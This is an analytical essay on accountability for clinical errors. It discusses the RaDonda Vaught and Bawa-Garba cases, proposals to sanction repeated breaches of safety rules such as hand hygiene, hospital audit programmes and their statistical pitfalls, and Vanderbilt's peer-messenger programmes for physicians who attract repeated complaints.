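Vanderbilt had recently installed a new records system that worked badly with its drug cabinets, and Vaught said nurses there used overrides every day. The imaging area had no barcode scanner. The hospital dismissed Vaught and settled with the family, but did not report the error to regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip. A state investigator later testified that Vanderbilt bore a heavy burden of responsibility for the death, but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

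Prosecutors accused the nurse RaDonda Vaught of reckless homicide, which requires conscious disregard of a risk. In March 2022 the jury convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and of the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide, which required only that she should have seen the risk. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Tennessee's nursing board had at first taken no action against her but revoked her licence in 2021. The homicide verdict shows how far criminal law can depart from just culture. Under David Marx's approach, managers would normally console or coach someone who failed to see a risk.

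Vaught had promptly admitted her mistake and also described it to state agents in a recorded interview, which the jury heard. The 2005 Act did not protect that interview because it does not cover what a nurse tells the police. In 2024 Kentucky went further than the federal law and gave healthcare workers immunity from prosecution for many unintentional errors, with exceptions that include gross negligence.

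### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician looking after him, underestimated how ill he was, acted late on an X-ray that showed pneumonia and did not ask the consultant to examine him. She also briefly stopped his resuscitation because she mistook him for another child, though this did not cause his death.

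She had recently returned from more than a year of maternity leave and was covering for an absent colleague. The consultant was away teaching for part of the day, the ward was short of nurses, and a computer failure delayed blood results for hours.

A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended two-year prison sentence. A professional tribunal then suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August. It reasoned that the jury had decided whether her failings were criminal, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public and maintain confidence in the profession. In doing so, the tribunal could take the hospital's failings into account. She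 later returned to practice.

Many doctors believed prosecutors had used the reflective notes she wrote for her training, and some said they would stop writing candidly about their own mistakes. Her defence organisation said the jury never saw those notes. The belief may still have done damage, because doctors decide what to write based on what they think a court can read.

### Whether prosecution reduces reporting

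There is little direct evidence that either conviction made staff report fewer errors. Comparing the number of reports before and after each conviction would not settle the question, because the number could also fall if staff made fewer errors, or rise if reporting software became easier to use. Researchers would need to compare similar hospitals where the threat of prosecution differed, ideally for errors they could also count by other means, such as searching patient records.

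The available evidence concerns blame more generally. *How were patient safety incidents responded to*, a review of 19 articles about the English NHS before the new framework, found that barriers to reporting included a culture of blame, lack of time and lack of feedback. Reports to the American aviation scheme rose when pilots gained immunity, which gives some reason to expect that prosecutions discourage reporting. But hospital staff had many reasons to stay quiet long before Vaught's trial, so the trial may have changed the number of reports only slightly. I expect a larger effect on what people write in them, which is harder to measure.

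### When nobody handles misconduct

A safety investigator who looks only for system causes may find misconduct and have no clear way to act on it. NHS hospitals have the Being fair tool for this, but NHS England ties its use to a systems-based review, and a hospital may decide that a familiar type of incident doesn't need one. One nurse's dangerous habit could then go unnoticed among drug errors that the hospital thinks it already understands.

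Bevan Brittan's *Has the NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), a law firm's response to the public inquiry into the Countess of Chester Hospital, argues that some NHS organisations have mistaken just culture for an absence of personal accountability. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a hospital can be slow to confront misconduct and still frighten the people who report it. Staff at the same hospital feared discipline for raising safety concerns, according to a statement by HSSIB's chief executive in *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report* (Taylor, 2026).

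Even a well-run investigation can leave families with unanswered questions. HSSIB's reports leave out the names of staff and hospitals, and American families cannot normally see the privileged analysis. In NHS hospitals, the duty of candour entitles families to hear that care caused significant harm, but the safety investigators will not tell them whether anyone was to blame or whether a death was preventable. For example, parents may learn that a ward was understaffed but never find out who decided to keep it open.

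### Running both inquiries at once

Defenders of the separation reply that a hospital can learn from an incident and judge people's conduct at the same time, provided different people do each job. The law already allows this. The American Act permits separate analyses of the same event, and HSSIB must co-operate on practical arrangements when a hospital or regulator is also investigating. HSSIB's *Sharing information* says that other bodies may interview the same staff and use the same patient records.

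Waiting for a disciplinary or criminal inquiry to finish before starting a safety investigation, or the reverse, can be dangerous. More than four years passed between Jack Adcock's death and Bawa-Garba's conviction, which is too long to leave a ward with too few nurses and unreliable computers. Equally, a surgeon suspected of operating while drunk should not be allowed to keep operating while a safety team studies the rota.

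Parallel inquiries interfere with each other. The law firm DAC Beachcroft warns that the number of organisations involved leaves "ample scope for confusion" about who should do what. Police may ask a hospital to pause its safety investigation, and NHS England allows longer deadlines in such cases. Witnesses may have to describe a patient's death several times.

If a nurse knows that the police are also investigating, a lawyer might well advise her to say nothing to her hospital's safety team, because prosecutors could obtain her statement. She would have much less to fear from speaking to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). The case for parallel inquiries is therefore weakest in ordinary NHS hospitals, where most investigations take place and where the employer that seeks to learn from her account also decides whether to discipline her. Hospitals could reduce the risk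 by keeping interview notes from the managers who handle discipline, but unless the law changes, they cannot promise to keep the notes from a court.

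## Sanctions for clinicians who repeatedly break safety rules

The tools for sorting honest errors from culpable conduct are used after an incident, but some of the most common rule-breaking in hospitals never produces one. A doctor who doesn't clean her hands between patients may carry bacteria from one to the next, but the second patient falls ill days later and nobody can trace the infection to her. She may skip hand cleaning several times a day for years. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, and Peter Pronovost, an anaesthetist at Johns Hopkins known for his work on checklists, used hand hygiene as their main example when they argued that hospitals should punish repeated rule-breaking.

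### The 2009 proposal

Wachter and Pronovost (2009), in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, accepted that well-meaning people make most errors, but thought hospitals had started to treat every failure as a flaw in the system. Wachter wrote in a post for The Health Care Blog (2009) that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands on only 30 to 70 per cent of the occasions that called for it, and that rates above 80 per cent were extremely rare. Hospitals told him they were trying to fix the system. But many already had gel dispensers every few feet and posters of managers cleaning their hands, so he thought the remaining problem was accountability. His own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge paperwork, but he could go five years without cleaning his hands and face no consequence.

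The two authors did not want hospitals to punish every breach. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, lists the conditions they set:

- the safety problem is important, and strong evidence shows that following the rule reduces harm;
- clinicians have learned about the rule and the evidence for it;
- the hospital has made the rule easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected side effects;
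- physicians understand which conduct they will have to answer for;
- the hospital has a fair and transparent way of auditing compliance.

The nurse with the faulty barcode scanner would escape punishment under these conditions, because her hospital had not made scanning easy.

Infection Control Today's *Preventing medical errors avoid blame game punish habitual offenders* sets out proposed penalties. Clinicians who persistently failed to clean their hands would have to retrain and would be barred from treating patients for a week without pay. Surgeons who repeatedly skipped the "time-out", a pause before an operation in which the team checks that it has the right patient, procedure and site, would have to retrain and would be barred from the operating theatre for two weeks without pay. Clinicians who repeatedly failed to use and sign a checklist when inserting catheters would face a similar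 penalty. Hospitals would impose these penalties only after warnings and counselling had failed. *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) says the penalties were meant to be the same for physicians, nurses and technicians, whoever employed them.

When people told Wachter that penalizing clinicians who repeatedly break safety rules would mean firing half the medical staff, he replied that "you'll have to suspend one physician, and then you'll be done" (*Is it time to put “no blame” in the corner?*, Today's Hospitalist, 2009). This was a guess, because he knew of no hospital that used such penalties for safety practices.

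His model was aviation. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told him that a co-pilot would never agree to take off with a captain who refused to complete the checklist, and that the airline would fire the captain. Aviation is a good comparison for the surgical time-out, which a team also does together before a single procedure, but a worse one for hand hygiene, because a nurse may need to clean her hands a hundred times in a shift, often with nobody watching.

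Wachter and Pronovost also argued that if doctors answered every criticism with "no blame", regulators and legislators would conclude that the profession was protecting its own members and would impose cruder rules from outside.

### Objections to the proposal

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who doubts that simple rules can identify culpable acts, and the Australian doctor Thomas Hugh replied to the article in a letter to the same journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Dekker and Hugh, 2010). They cited a two-year study of a large organisation where, they wrote, penalties had failed to deter undesirable behaviour and had led people to hide it, while intervention by peers had worked better. They also raised Dekker's question of who decides which acts are culpable, and noted that experts were still unsure about exactly when and how staff should clean their hands.

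*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007), the study behind the letter, followed an anonymous "safety-critical organization" of 1,400 people, which it does not describe as a hospital. At first, front-line operators had to report incidents to their line managers, who mostly responded with a reminder, coaching or retraining. About six months into the study, the organisation let operators report in confidence to safety staff who did the same job. Operators then filed more reports, and the reports were more detailed and relevant.

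This supports only part of the letter's claim. Under the old system, operators confessed readily because a short confession ended the matter. One admitted that he had not told the truth about an incident, with his manager's encouragement. The study is therefore good evidence that punishment distorts what people tell investigators. But Dekker and Laursen studied reporting, mainly through interviews, and did not count how often people broke a known rule before and after being penalised. Operators also attributed their increased reporting more to being able to make a difference than to no longer fearing punishment. A hospital that audits hand hygiene does not depend on confessions in the same way, because an observer can see whether someone uses the gel.

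Harry Peled, a physician in California, asked in a second letter who would decide which practices were important enough to enforce. Safety campaigners had urged intensive care units to keep patients' blood glucose between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, and many doctors who objected were told that they had not kept up with the evidence. A large trial then found that the tight target caused more deaths than a looser one. If hospitals had suspended doctors for missing the target, they would have punished the doctors who were right.

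Wachter and Pronovost conceded much of this in their reply. They said that hospitals should begin with a few practices that are fairly easy to follow, rest on strong and lasting evidence, and have not improved enough by other means. Hand hygiene qualified, but glucose control did not. To deal with concealment, they suggested stronger auditing, including video cameras, computerised alerts and secret observers, because colleagues avoid informing on one another. In a 2010 survey cited by Wachter, a third of the physicians who could name an impaired or incompetent colleague admitted that they had not reported the person. Secret observers would catch people who behave well only when they think someone is watching, but as Wachter and Pronovost recognised, they may also reduce the openness that hospitals need when staff discuss their own mistakes.

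### Managers and institutions

In a 2012 article, Wachter asked whether the individual clinician was always the right person to hold to account. By then, most outside pressure in the United States fell on hospitals, which passed it down to their units and sometimes to individual doctors. Wachter warned that hospitals could push responsibility too far down. He described how Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader at an American teaching hospital, would call a nurse into her office after a serious error and ask whether the nurse had done it on purpose. If the nurse said no, Ives-Erickson took the blame herself, saying she was responsible for creating safe systems.

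*Health care needs greater accountability not excuses* (2011), a blog post from the Armstrong Institute, the patient safety institute at Johns Hopkins, applies the same idea to hand hygiene. It recounts a conversation with an executive who listened to a long description of training, posters and published compliance rates, then asked where the accountability was. According to the post, other industries help their staff to comply and also hold local managers responsible for poor results.

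Wachter's main example of personal failure is a death that his own conditions for sanctions would probably not cover. A 36-year-old man hit his head playing basketball and became steadily more ill. A doctor at his small rural hospital twice asked a neurologist at the regional centre to accept him, but the neurologist refused. The patient eventually got there through another physician. When the patient deteriorated overnight, the neurologist, reached at home, said he would see him in the morning. By then the patient had died of a stroke caused by a torn artery. Wachter thought the refusal to come in seemed like a personal failing, and it is hard to disagree. But the proposed sanctions suit simple acts that an auditor can observe and count, and this was a failure of judgement and duty.

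### Why clinicians break rules

A penalty can change behavior only if people notice that they have a choice and are able to choose differently. Only some lapses in hand hygiene meet both conditions. ISHN's *Causes of hand hygiene noncompliance* lists reasons that staff at eight American hospitals gave when coaches stopped them immediately after they failed to clean their hands. Some had forgotten or been distracted, and others found the dispenser badly placed, broken or empty.

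Forgetting is an error, not a violation. Fear of suspension might make someone more careful for a while, but people who forget often don't know they have done it. In *Attitudes and Perceptions Toward Hand Hygiene Among Nursing Students and Nurses*, nurses estimated on average that they cleaned their hands about 93 per cent of the times they were required to. Auditors at other hospitals have usually recorded far lower rates. A nurse who believes they comply that often has no reason to think the threat of suspension applies to them, and would probably learn more from seeing their own results.

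Time pressure is harder to classify. If a nurse enters patients' rooms 60 times in a shift and cleans her hands for 20 seconds on the way in and again on the way out, she spends 40 minutes cleaning them. If her manager has given her a full shift of other work, she will have to drop something, and the threat of a penalty may only change what she drops. Penalizing the manager who sets the workload could do more. The same applies to a broken dispenser, which the nurse can report but usually cannot replace.

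In 2006 René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, and his colleagues described how whole workplaces gradually drift away from their rules. A hospital writes a rule with a margin of safety. Staff then start taking shortcuts that use up some of that margin, because they are under pressure to treat more patients and benefit a little from finishing sooner. Nothing bad happens for a long time, and supervisors tolerate the shortcuts because the work gets done. Eventually new staff learn the shortcuts as normal practice, while a few people break the rules more seriously.

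Punishing one person on a ward where breaking the rule is common would seem arbitrary, and David Marx would have managers coach everyone instead. But sanctions could still help if the hospital first announced a date from which it would enforce the rule, and then enforced it for senior staff too. Staff could then no longer assume that nobody minded if they broke it.

Penalties probably help most where status protects people. In 2012 most American physicians were self-employed and could take their patients, and the income from them, to another hospital. Wachter thought this explained why hospitals that disciplined nurses for reckless behaviour left doctors alone. A senior surgeon who skips the time-out because nobody dares to object is making a conscious choice, is able to comply and expects no consequences. A credible sanction changes that expectation, but a hospital afraid of losing the surgeon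 may never impose it.

### Vanderbilt's programme

The best-documented attempt to combine measurement with consequences was at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the Tennessee hospital that later dismissed the nurse RaDonda Vaught. Talbot, Johnson and colleagues (2013) report in *Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence* that five years of annual training, awareness events and limited observation had achieved little. In 2009 the hospital began sending observers to all its wards and clinics. Each area supplied an observer, who had to watch an area where they neither worked nor supervised anyone. Observers usually made 20 observations a month, recording whether staff cleaned their hands before entering and on leaving a patient's surroundings.

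Vanderbilt let departments reclaim part of what they paid into the hospital's malpractice insurance fund, up to 2.5 per cent of a year's premiums, if the whole medical centre met its hand hygiene targets. A doctor with a $10,000 premium could gain $250. Poor results in one department could therefore cost the others their rebate. Hand hygiene also counted towards the bonuses of the medical centre's leaders. They raised the main target from 75 per cent in the first year to 92 per cent in the third.

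In November 2010 a committee of senior doctors and nurses began reviewing each area's results monthly. Leaders of a lagging unit first received a confidential letter with their scores and attended an informal meeting. If nothing changed, they had a formal meeting that included their department chair or hospital director. A unit that still resisted had to agree a corrective plan with stated consequences for failure. Observers also began speaking to individuals when they saw a miss, using a form of respectful conversation that Vanderbilt had developed to address unprofessional behaviour.

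On inpatient wards, average compliance rose from 52 per cent before the programme to 67 per cent after the launch, and to 87 per cent in the phase with letters and conversations. Talbot and colleagues' overall figures rise slightly more, from 52 to 89 per cent, because the later ones include outpatient clinics, where staff complied more often. The baseline did not cover those clinics, and it rests on only about 105 observations a month, compared with 3,665 in the last phase.

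Infections linked to catheters and ventilators fell as hand hygiene compliance rose. Compliance statistically accounted for 70 per cent of the month-to-month variation in infections (R² = 0.70). This is limited evidence that better hand hygiene caused the fall, because both measures improved over the same years, and any two measures that do so will tend to correlate. Vanderbilt was also running other infection-control projects at the time, and Talbot and colleagues said they could not attribute the fall to hand hygiene.

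The programme is weak evidence for suspending people. Several physicians and nurses faced individual interventions, but Talbot and colleagues describe no suspensions, and most of the consequences were mild and fell on units. The study also had no comparison hospital and could not separate the effects of the money, the letters, the conversations and the monitoring itself.

Mild consequences for groups have worked elsewhere too. *Effectiveness of a Ward level target accountability strategy for hand hygiene* describes a scheme that required any ward that missed its target for a third month to form a task force. No ward had to form one, because most were already worried by the second month. Hand hygiene improved most clearly among nurses. Doctors changed less, probably because senior doctors moved between wards and didn't have a single ward's target to meet.

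### Hospitals that looked for local causes

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, took a different approach with the eight hospitals where coaches had asked staff about their misses. Chassin, Mayer and Nether (2015), in *Improving hand hygiene at eight hospitals in the United States by targeting*, report that secret observers and coaches identified 41 causes of missed hand hygiene, which the teams sorted into 24 groups. The main causes differed greatly between hospitals, so each hospital designed its own remedies. Another poster, for example, would not have helped where the dispensers were in the wrong place. Average compliance rose from 47.5 to 81 per cent and stayed there for the remaining 11 months of the project.

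The Commission turned the method into an online tool, which all 12 hospitals of the Memorial Hermann system in Texas used from 2010. Infection Control Today's *Hand hygiene improvement tool linked decrease HAIs Memorial Hermann Health System* reports that hand hygiene compliance there rose from 58.1 to 95.6 per cent, based on 31,600 observations. *Using the Targeted Solutions Tool® to Improve Hand Hygiene Compliance Is Associated* (Shabot, Chassin and colleagues, 2016) reports that among adults in intensive care, bloodstream infections from central lines fell by 49 per cent and pneumonia linked to ventilators by 45 per cent. Shabot and colleagues call this an association, and as at Vanderbilt, other causes could have contributed.

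| Programme | Main method | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, inpatient wards | Targets, small rebates, escalating pressure on units | 52% | 87% |
| Eight hospitals with the Joint Commission | Finding and fixing each hospital's own causes | 47.5% | 81% |
| Memorial Hermann, 12 hospitals | The same method, through an online tool | 58.1% | 95.6% |

These figures cannot show which method is better, because the hospitals chose to take part, started from different levels and may have counted misses differently. Joint Commission staff also helped to write both evaluations of their own method. But the results weaken one step in the 2009 argument. Wachter and Pronovost inferred from years of low compliance that hand hygiene was no longer mainly a systems problem, yet at that time eight hospitals were making large gains by asking their own staff what had gone wrong.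 Hospitals that had put up dispensers and posters without asking their staff still had systems changes left to try.

### Behaviour in front of auditors

All of these numbers come from observers, and staff may notice they are being watched. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues tested this at a Toronto hospital with an electronic system that logged each use of the hand-rub dispensers. Staff used the hallway dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. An audit can therefore record high compliance on a ward where staff often skip the hand rub at other times.

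Part of the rise in Vanderbilt's measured compliance from 67 to 87 per cent may be due to staff recognising the observers, and there is no way to work out how much. Once observers started correcting people, everyone knew who they were, and Talbot and colleagues accepted that true compliance was probably lower than they measured. The hospital's leaders thought the benefit of immediate feedback outweighed the loss of accuracy.

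Other measures can help to check an audit. *WHO multimodal strategy for improving hand hygiene supported within the organization's management* describes a Brazilian hospital that asked patients to monitor staff and tied the results to employees' share of the profits. Recorded compliance rose from 75 to 83 per cent in three years, while alcohol rub use per patient-day more than doubled. Both measures indicate that hand hygiene improved, but by very different amounts. Patients may have overestimated compliance at the start, or staff may have used more rub per cleaning.

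Sanctions would worsen the problem of visible auditors, since staff who could lose a week's pay have more reason to watch for them. Secret observers avoid this only if they stay secret, and a hospital that penalises someone normally has to say what the observer saw and when. The fear of sanctions may also wear off. Ling, How and colleagues (2011) recall in *Creativity in hand hygiene program* that fear drove high compliance at Singapore General Hospital during the SARS outbreak, but that staff did not keep it up afterwards. Those staff feared a disease rather than their managers, but the effect of an occasional suspension might fade in the same way.

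### How many people a hospital would wrongly punish

Even a perfectly secret and accurate audit covers only a sample of what each person does. A hypothetical hospital employs 500 clinicians, of whom 450 clean their hands 95 per cent of the time and 50 do so 70 per cent of the time. Observers watch each clinician 20 times, and the hospital flags anyone with three or more misses.

A good complier misses one time in 20 on average, but some will have an unlucky run. If each observation is independent, the chance of at least three misses is

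1 − (0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸) ≈ 0.075.

The terms in brackets are the chances of no misses, one miss and two misses. The same calculation with a 30 per cent miss rate gives about 0.96 for a poor complier. So the audit catches 48 of the 50 poor compliers, but it also flags about 34 of the 450 good ones because there are so many of them. Of the 82 people flagged, roughly two in five clean their hands 95 per cent of the time. If the hospital suspended everyone on the list for a week, it would punish 34 people who comply more reliably than the average clinician in almost any programme described above.

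Repeating the audit makes this worse if each flag leads straight to a penalty. With monthly audits, about 61 per cent of the good compliers would be flagged at least once within a year. Raising the threshold protects them but misses more of the others. More observations would help, but watching 500 people 20 times each takes 10,000 observations, nearly three months' work for Vanderbilt's entire network of observers.

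A graduated response takes fewer resources. Suppose the first flag leads only to a conversation and another 20 observations. If nobody changes their behaviour, the second round flags about 46 of the poor compliers again but only two or three of the good ones. A third round would probably leave no good compliers on the list. The hospital can therefore act on weak evidence as long as the action is mild, and reserve suspensions for people who fail several rounds in a row. The rounds need to be consecutive because a rule that counted any three flags over a career would eventually catch almost everybody.

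Clinicians and patients seem to accept escalation of this kind. Driver, Katz and colleagues (2014), in *Responding to Clinicians Who Fail to Follow Patient Safety Practices*, surveyed 183 doctors, nurses, medical students and patients in San Francisco. All groups supported feedback after a lapse. They were more willing to support fines, suspension or dismissal for skipping a surgical time-out than for failing to clean hands, and patients wanted penalties after fewer lapses than nurses and trainees did. Only 20 patients took part, and Wachter was one of the researchers, so the survey is a rough guide to opinion at one institution.

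Repeated misses are unlikely to be bad luck, but they can still result from bad working conditions. A careful nurse who works beside a dispenser that is usually empty will fail the second and third rounds as surely as someone who doesn't care, because the same problem causes her misses each time. The first conversation therefore has to cover why she missed, and somebody has to check the dispenser before the second round begins.

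## Messages from peers to physicians with repeated complaints

The respectful conversations in Vanderbilt's hand-hygiene programme came from an older effort to deal with doctors who attract repeated complaints. Gerald Hickson, a paediatrician at Vanderbilt, and his colleagues built two programmes in which trained peers tell a clinician about complaints or reports made against them. The Patient Advocacy Reporting System (PARS) uses complaints from patients and families, and the Co-Worker Observation Reporting System (CORS) uses reports from staff. Both start with a private conversation and bring in someone with authority only if the complaints or reports continue.

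### From a patient's complaint to a risk score

Hospitals in PARS send the complaints they record to Vanderbilt's Center for Patient and Professional Advocacy. Pichert, Hoffman and colleagues describe the process in their account of Sanford Health, a large, mostly rural American hospital system that adopted it in 2011. Coders split each report into separate complaints, so a patient who says that the doctor came late, examined her hastily and never sent her test results has made three complaints. An algorithm then gives every physician a risk score based on about four years of complaints, with the latest year counting most. Vanderbilt keeps the formula private, so outsiders cannot check the weights.

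Physicians whose scores suggest a risk of lawsuits, generally the top 3 to 8 per cent of a medical group, get a visit from another physician. Vanderbilt advises hospitals not to send a competitor or a close friend. The messenger and the local organisers must first agree that the physician stands out. The messenger then shows the physician how they compare with local and national colleagues, hands over the text of the complaints, and leaves the physician to work out what to change.

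### Reports from co-workers

Webb, Dmochowski and colleagues (2016), in *Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability for Disrespectful and Unsafe Behaviors*, explain CORS through the example of a surgeon whose hospital had agreed on steps to reduce infections, including changing gown and gloves at certain points in an operation. When a colleague reminded him to change them, he said it wasn't necessary and carried on, and a nurse filed a report.

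A risk manager reads each report within two hours to look for unlawful or egregious conduct. If the manager finds none, a trained messenger, usually from the same department, receives the report within one business day and should deliver it to the physician within five business days. Messengers do not ask for a confession or a promise. In the example, the surgeon told the messenger that the evidence for changing gloves was mixed. The messenger acknowledged this, reminded him that the department had agreed to follow every step, and asked him to reconsider.

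A third report within three years leads to a meeting with the department chair or a delegate, who brings a folder comparing the physician with colleagues. Vanderbilt chose this threshold by polling its department chairs anonymously. Half wanted three reports, a quarter wanted two, and the rest wanted four or five. The threshold is therefore based on what the chairs would accept rather than on the risk to patients. The programme has since moved to a formula that gives more weight to recent and severe reports.

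Hickson's team draws the steps as a pyramid, with most staff at the bottom and very few at the top.

| Step | What leads to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Informal conversation | A single report | A peer shares it in private |
| Level 1, awareness | Three co-worker reports in three years, or a high patient-complaint score | A peer or department chair shows the physician the pattern |
| Level 2, guided intervention | New co-worker reports after level 1, or a high complaint score after two or three rounds of it | A leader sets a written plan, which may require a medical or psychological assessment |
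| Level 3, discipline | The physician will not or cannot change | The hospital begins its formal disciplinary process |

Allegations of crime, discrimination, harassment, sexual misconduct or working while impaired skip the early steps and go straight to the officials who investigate them. The level 2 assessment is useful because doctors have found serious physical illness, psychiatric illness or cognitive impairment in some physicians with many complaints.

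### How few physicians attract the reports

Between 2012 and 2014, Vanderbilt's staff filed 344 CORS reports about its 1,352 physicians. About 85 per cent of physicians had none, while 34 (3 per cent) accounted for 42 per cent of the reports. Chance cannot explain this concentration, because if the reports had been distributed at random, only about three physicians would have received three or more.

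The same pattern holds on a larger scale. *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers* (Cooper, Hickson and colleagues, 2024) followed 35,120 physicians in the national CORS network over five years. Only 9.1 per cent had any report, and 1 per cent had a pattern of reports. Among surgeons, 13.8 per cent had a report, compared with 5.6 per cent of physicians who do no surgery or other procedures. Surgeons may behave worse, or they may work under more stress and in closer contact with people who can report them.

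### Lawsuits and surgical complications

Hickson's team first looked at lawsuits, in a 2002 study that followed 645 physicians at a large medical centre for about six years. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Vanderbilt team outlines malpractice risk in JAMA* lists three predictors of being sued: patient complaints, a heavy workload and working as a surgeon. A statistical model combined these predictors with the physician's sex. When it compared a physician who had been sued with one who had not, it rated the sued physician as the higher risk 81 per cent of the time.

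The study cannot support Rice's claim, in *Why some doctors get sued more than others*, that the researchers had proven that nice doctors get sued less. It counted complaints and lawsuits over the same years, so a patient whose operation went badly could have complained about the surgeon and then sued over the same injury. Some of the study's accuracy in identifying which doctors were sued also came from knowing which ones were busy surgeons, and a hospital can find that out without collecting complaints.

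Later studies looked at harm to patients. *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk* (2017) covered 32,125 surgical patients. After adjustment, complications were about 14 per cent more common among patients of the surgeons with the most complaints than among patients of those with the fewest.

Two years later, Cooper, Spain and colleagues repeated the exercise with co-worker reports in *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications*. They followed 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons at Vanderbilt and Stanford for 30 days after surgery. Complications affected 10.7 per cent of patients whose surgeon had no reports in the previous three years, and 14.1 per cent of those whose surgeon had four or more. But the surgeons with many reports also had sicker patients and longer operations. Adjusting for such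 differences narrowed the gap. Compared with surgeons who had no reports, the complication rate was then 14.3 per cent higher for those with one to three reports and 11.9 per cent higher for those with four or more. From a base of 10.7 per cent, that is one or two extra complications per hundred patients.

This result is fragile. It is at the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.05), and surgeons with the most reports did no worse than those with a few, which is unexpected if bad behaviour causes complications. Deaths, repeat operations and readmissions did not differ significantly. The surgeons also operated on an average of 68 patients each in the study, so a few unusual surgeons could have shifted the figures.

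There is better evidence that rudeness can cause mistakes. Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment in which Arieh Riskin and others randomly assigned neonatal teams to a simulation with or without a rude consultant. The teams exposed to rudeness were worse at diagnosing the baby's condition and treating a complication. Because the assignment was random, sicker patients cannot explain the difference, but a simulation cannot measure how often rudeness harms real babies.

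### Whether physicians improve after a message

At Sanford, messengers had visited 124 high-risk physicians by 2016. Of these, 60 per cent substantially reduced their scores, 33 per cent did not and 7 per cent left. In an earlier evaluation of 373 physicians at 16 American medical centres, 64 per cent improved their scores by at least 15 per cent. Webb and colleagues studied co-worker reports but could follow only 17 physicians for a full year after a level 1 meeting. Twelve of them (71 per cent) had no further reports.

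None of these evaluations compared the physicians with similar physicians whom nobody had approached. This matters because physicians enter the programmes after an unusually high number of complaints, and that number will tend to fall the next year even if nobody speaks to them, an effect called regression to the mean.

Vanderbilt's own counts allow a rough estimate of its size. Suppose each physician attracts reports at a steady personal rate, and these rates vary between physicians in a way that matches the 2012–2014 figures. (A gamma distribution with a shape of 0.18 matches them almost exactly.) A physician with *n* reports in three years then has a chance of about

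0.837^(*n* + 0.18)

of receiving none in the following year, without any intervention. That comes to 57 per cent for someone with three reports and 33 per cent for someone with six. Averaged over all physicians with three or more, it is about 49 per cent.

So roughly half of the 17 physicians would probably have had a clean year anyway. Twelve did, more than expected, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in 16. Staff were filing more reports over the period, which makes the clean records a little more impressive. Even so, the often-quoted 71 per cent greatly overstates what the meetings achieved. A hospital could learn more by randomly choosing which flagged physicians hear from a messenger now and which in six months.

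The financial case has a similar weakness. Pichert and colleagues calculate that Sanford saved $4 on malpractice costs for every $1 it spent on PARS. They assumed that the programme caused a quarter of the fall in those costs, a share taken from Vanderbilt's own research. The return was still positive when they assumed 10 per cent, but the study could not measure the true share. Vanderbilt also charges hospitals for the service, and its advocacy centre paid for the 2019 study of surgical complications.

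The upper levels of the pyramid have been tested even less. Five of the 17 physicians received further reports after their meeting, yet in the programme's early years only two physicians at Vanderbilt reached level 2 and none reached level 3. Hickson's team would say that the programme is meant to work this way, since most people correct themselves. But these numbers don't show how much the messages' effect depends on physicians believing that discipline could follow.

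### A test in Australian hospitals

Another drawback of counting reports is that they can fall when staff give up on reporting. Westbrook, Urwin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours*, instead asked staff what they had experienced. They studied Ethos, an Australian programme. It is adapted from Vanderbilt's, but also trains staff to speak up and lets them send colleagues praise. Across five hospitals, the share of staff who experienced incivility or bullying at least weekly fell from 41.7 per cent before the programme to 35.5 per cent about three years later.

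Almost all the clear improvement was among managers, administrators and non-clinical staff such as cleaners. Nurses reported a small improvement that could easily be chance, and doctors reported almost none. The response rate also dropped from 31 to 17 per cent, the pandemic came between the two surveys, and there were no comparison hospitals. Westbrook and colleagues reasonably point out that the pandemic should have made behaviour worse, but it also let some office staff work from home, away from rude colleagues.

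### Reports that nobody investigates

CORS messengers deliver most reports without anyone checking whether they are true. A physician may therefore hear an accusation from someone they cannot identify, about an event they remember differently. Webb and colleagues reply that investigating adds little, because witnesses disagree and a single report leads only to a conversation. They focus on the pattern of reports and train leaders not to argue over individual ones.

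Acting on untested reports is reasonable for one private talk, but less so at level 2, where a physician may have to undergo a psychiatric assessment because of several such reports. Several unreliable reports are still unreliable together if they come from the same feud. Vanderbilt's reviewers look for signs that staff are ganging up on someone. By 2016 they had found no report made in bad faith, though a careful liar would be hard to spot.

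Messengers provide some protection by screening reports. In the first five months of tracking, they delivered 59 of 70 reports and held back others that seemed petty, vague or unfair, or that concerned a system fault that someone was already fixing. *Implementation of Peer Messengers to Deliver Feedback* (Baldwin, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2023) found much the same when three medical centres extended the programme to nurses. About a fifth of the 590 reports never reached the nurse concerned, in 4 per cent of cases because the trouble came from a new system or policy.

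When physicians blame the system for the reports about them, leaders remind them that colleagues in the same system do not attract such reports. Like the substitution test, this comparison fails when a whole department behaves badly. Pichert and colleagues accept that several high scores in one department may point to a problem with the department itself.

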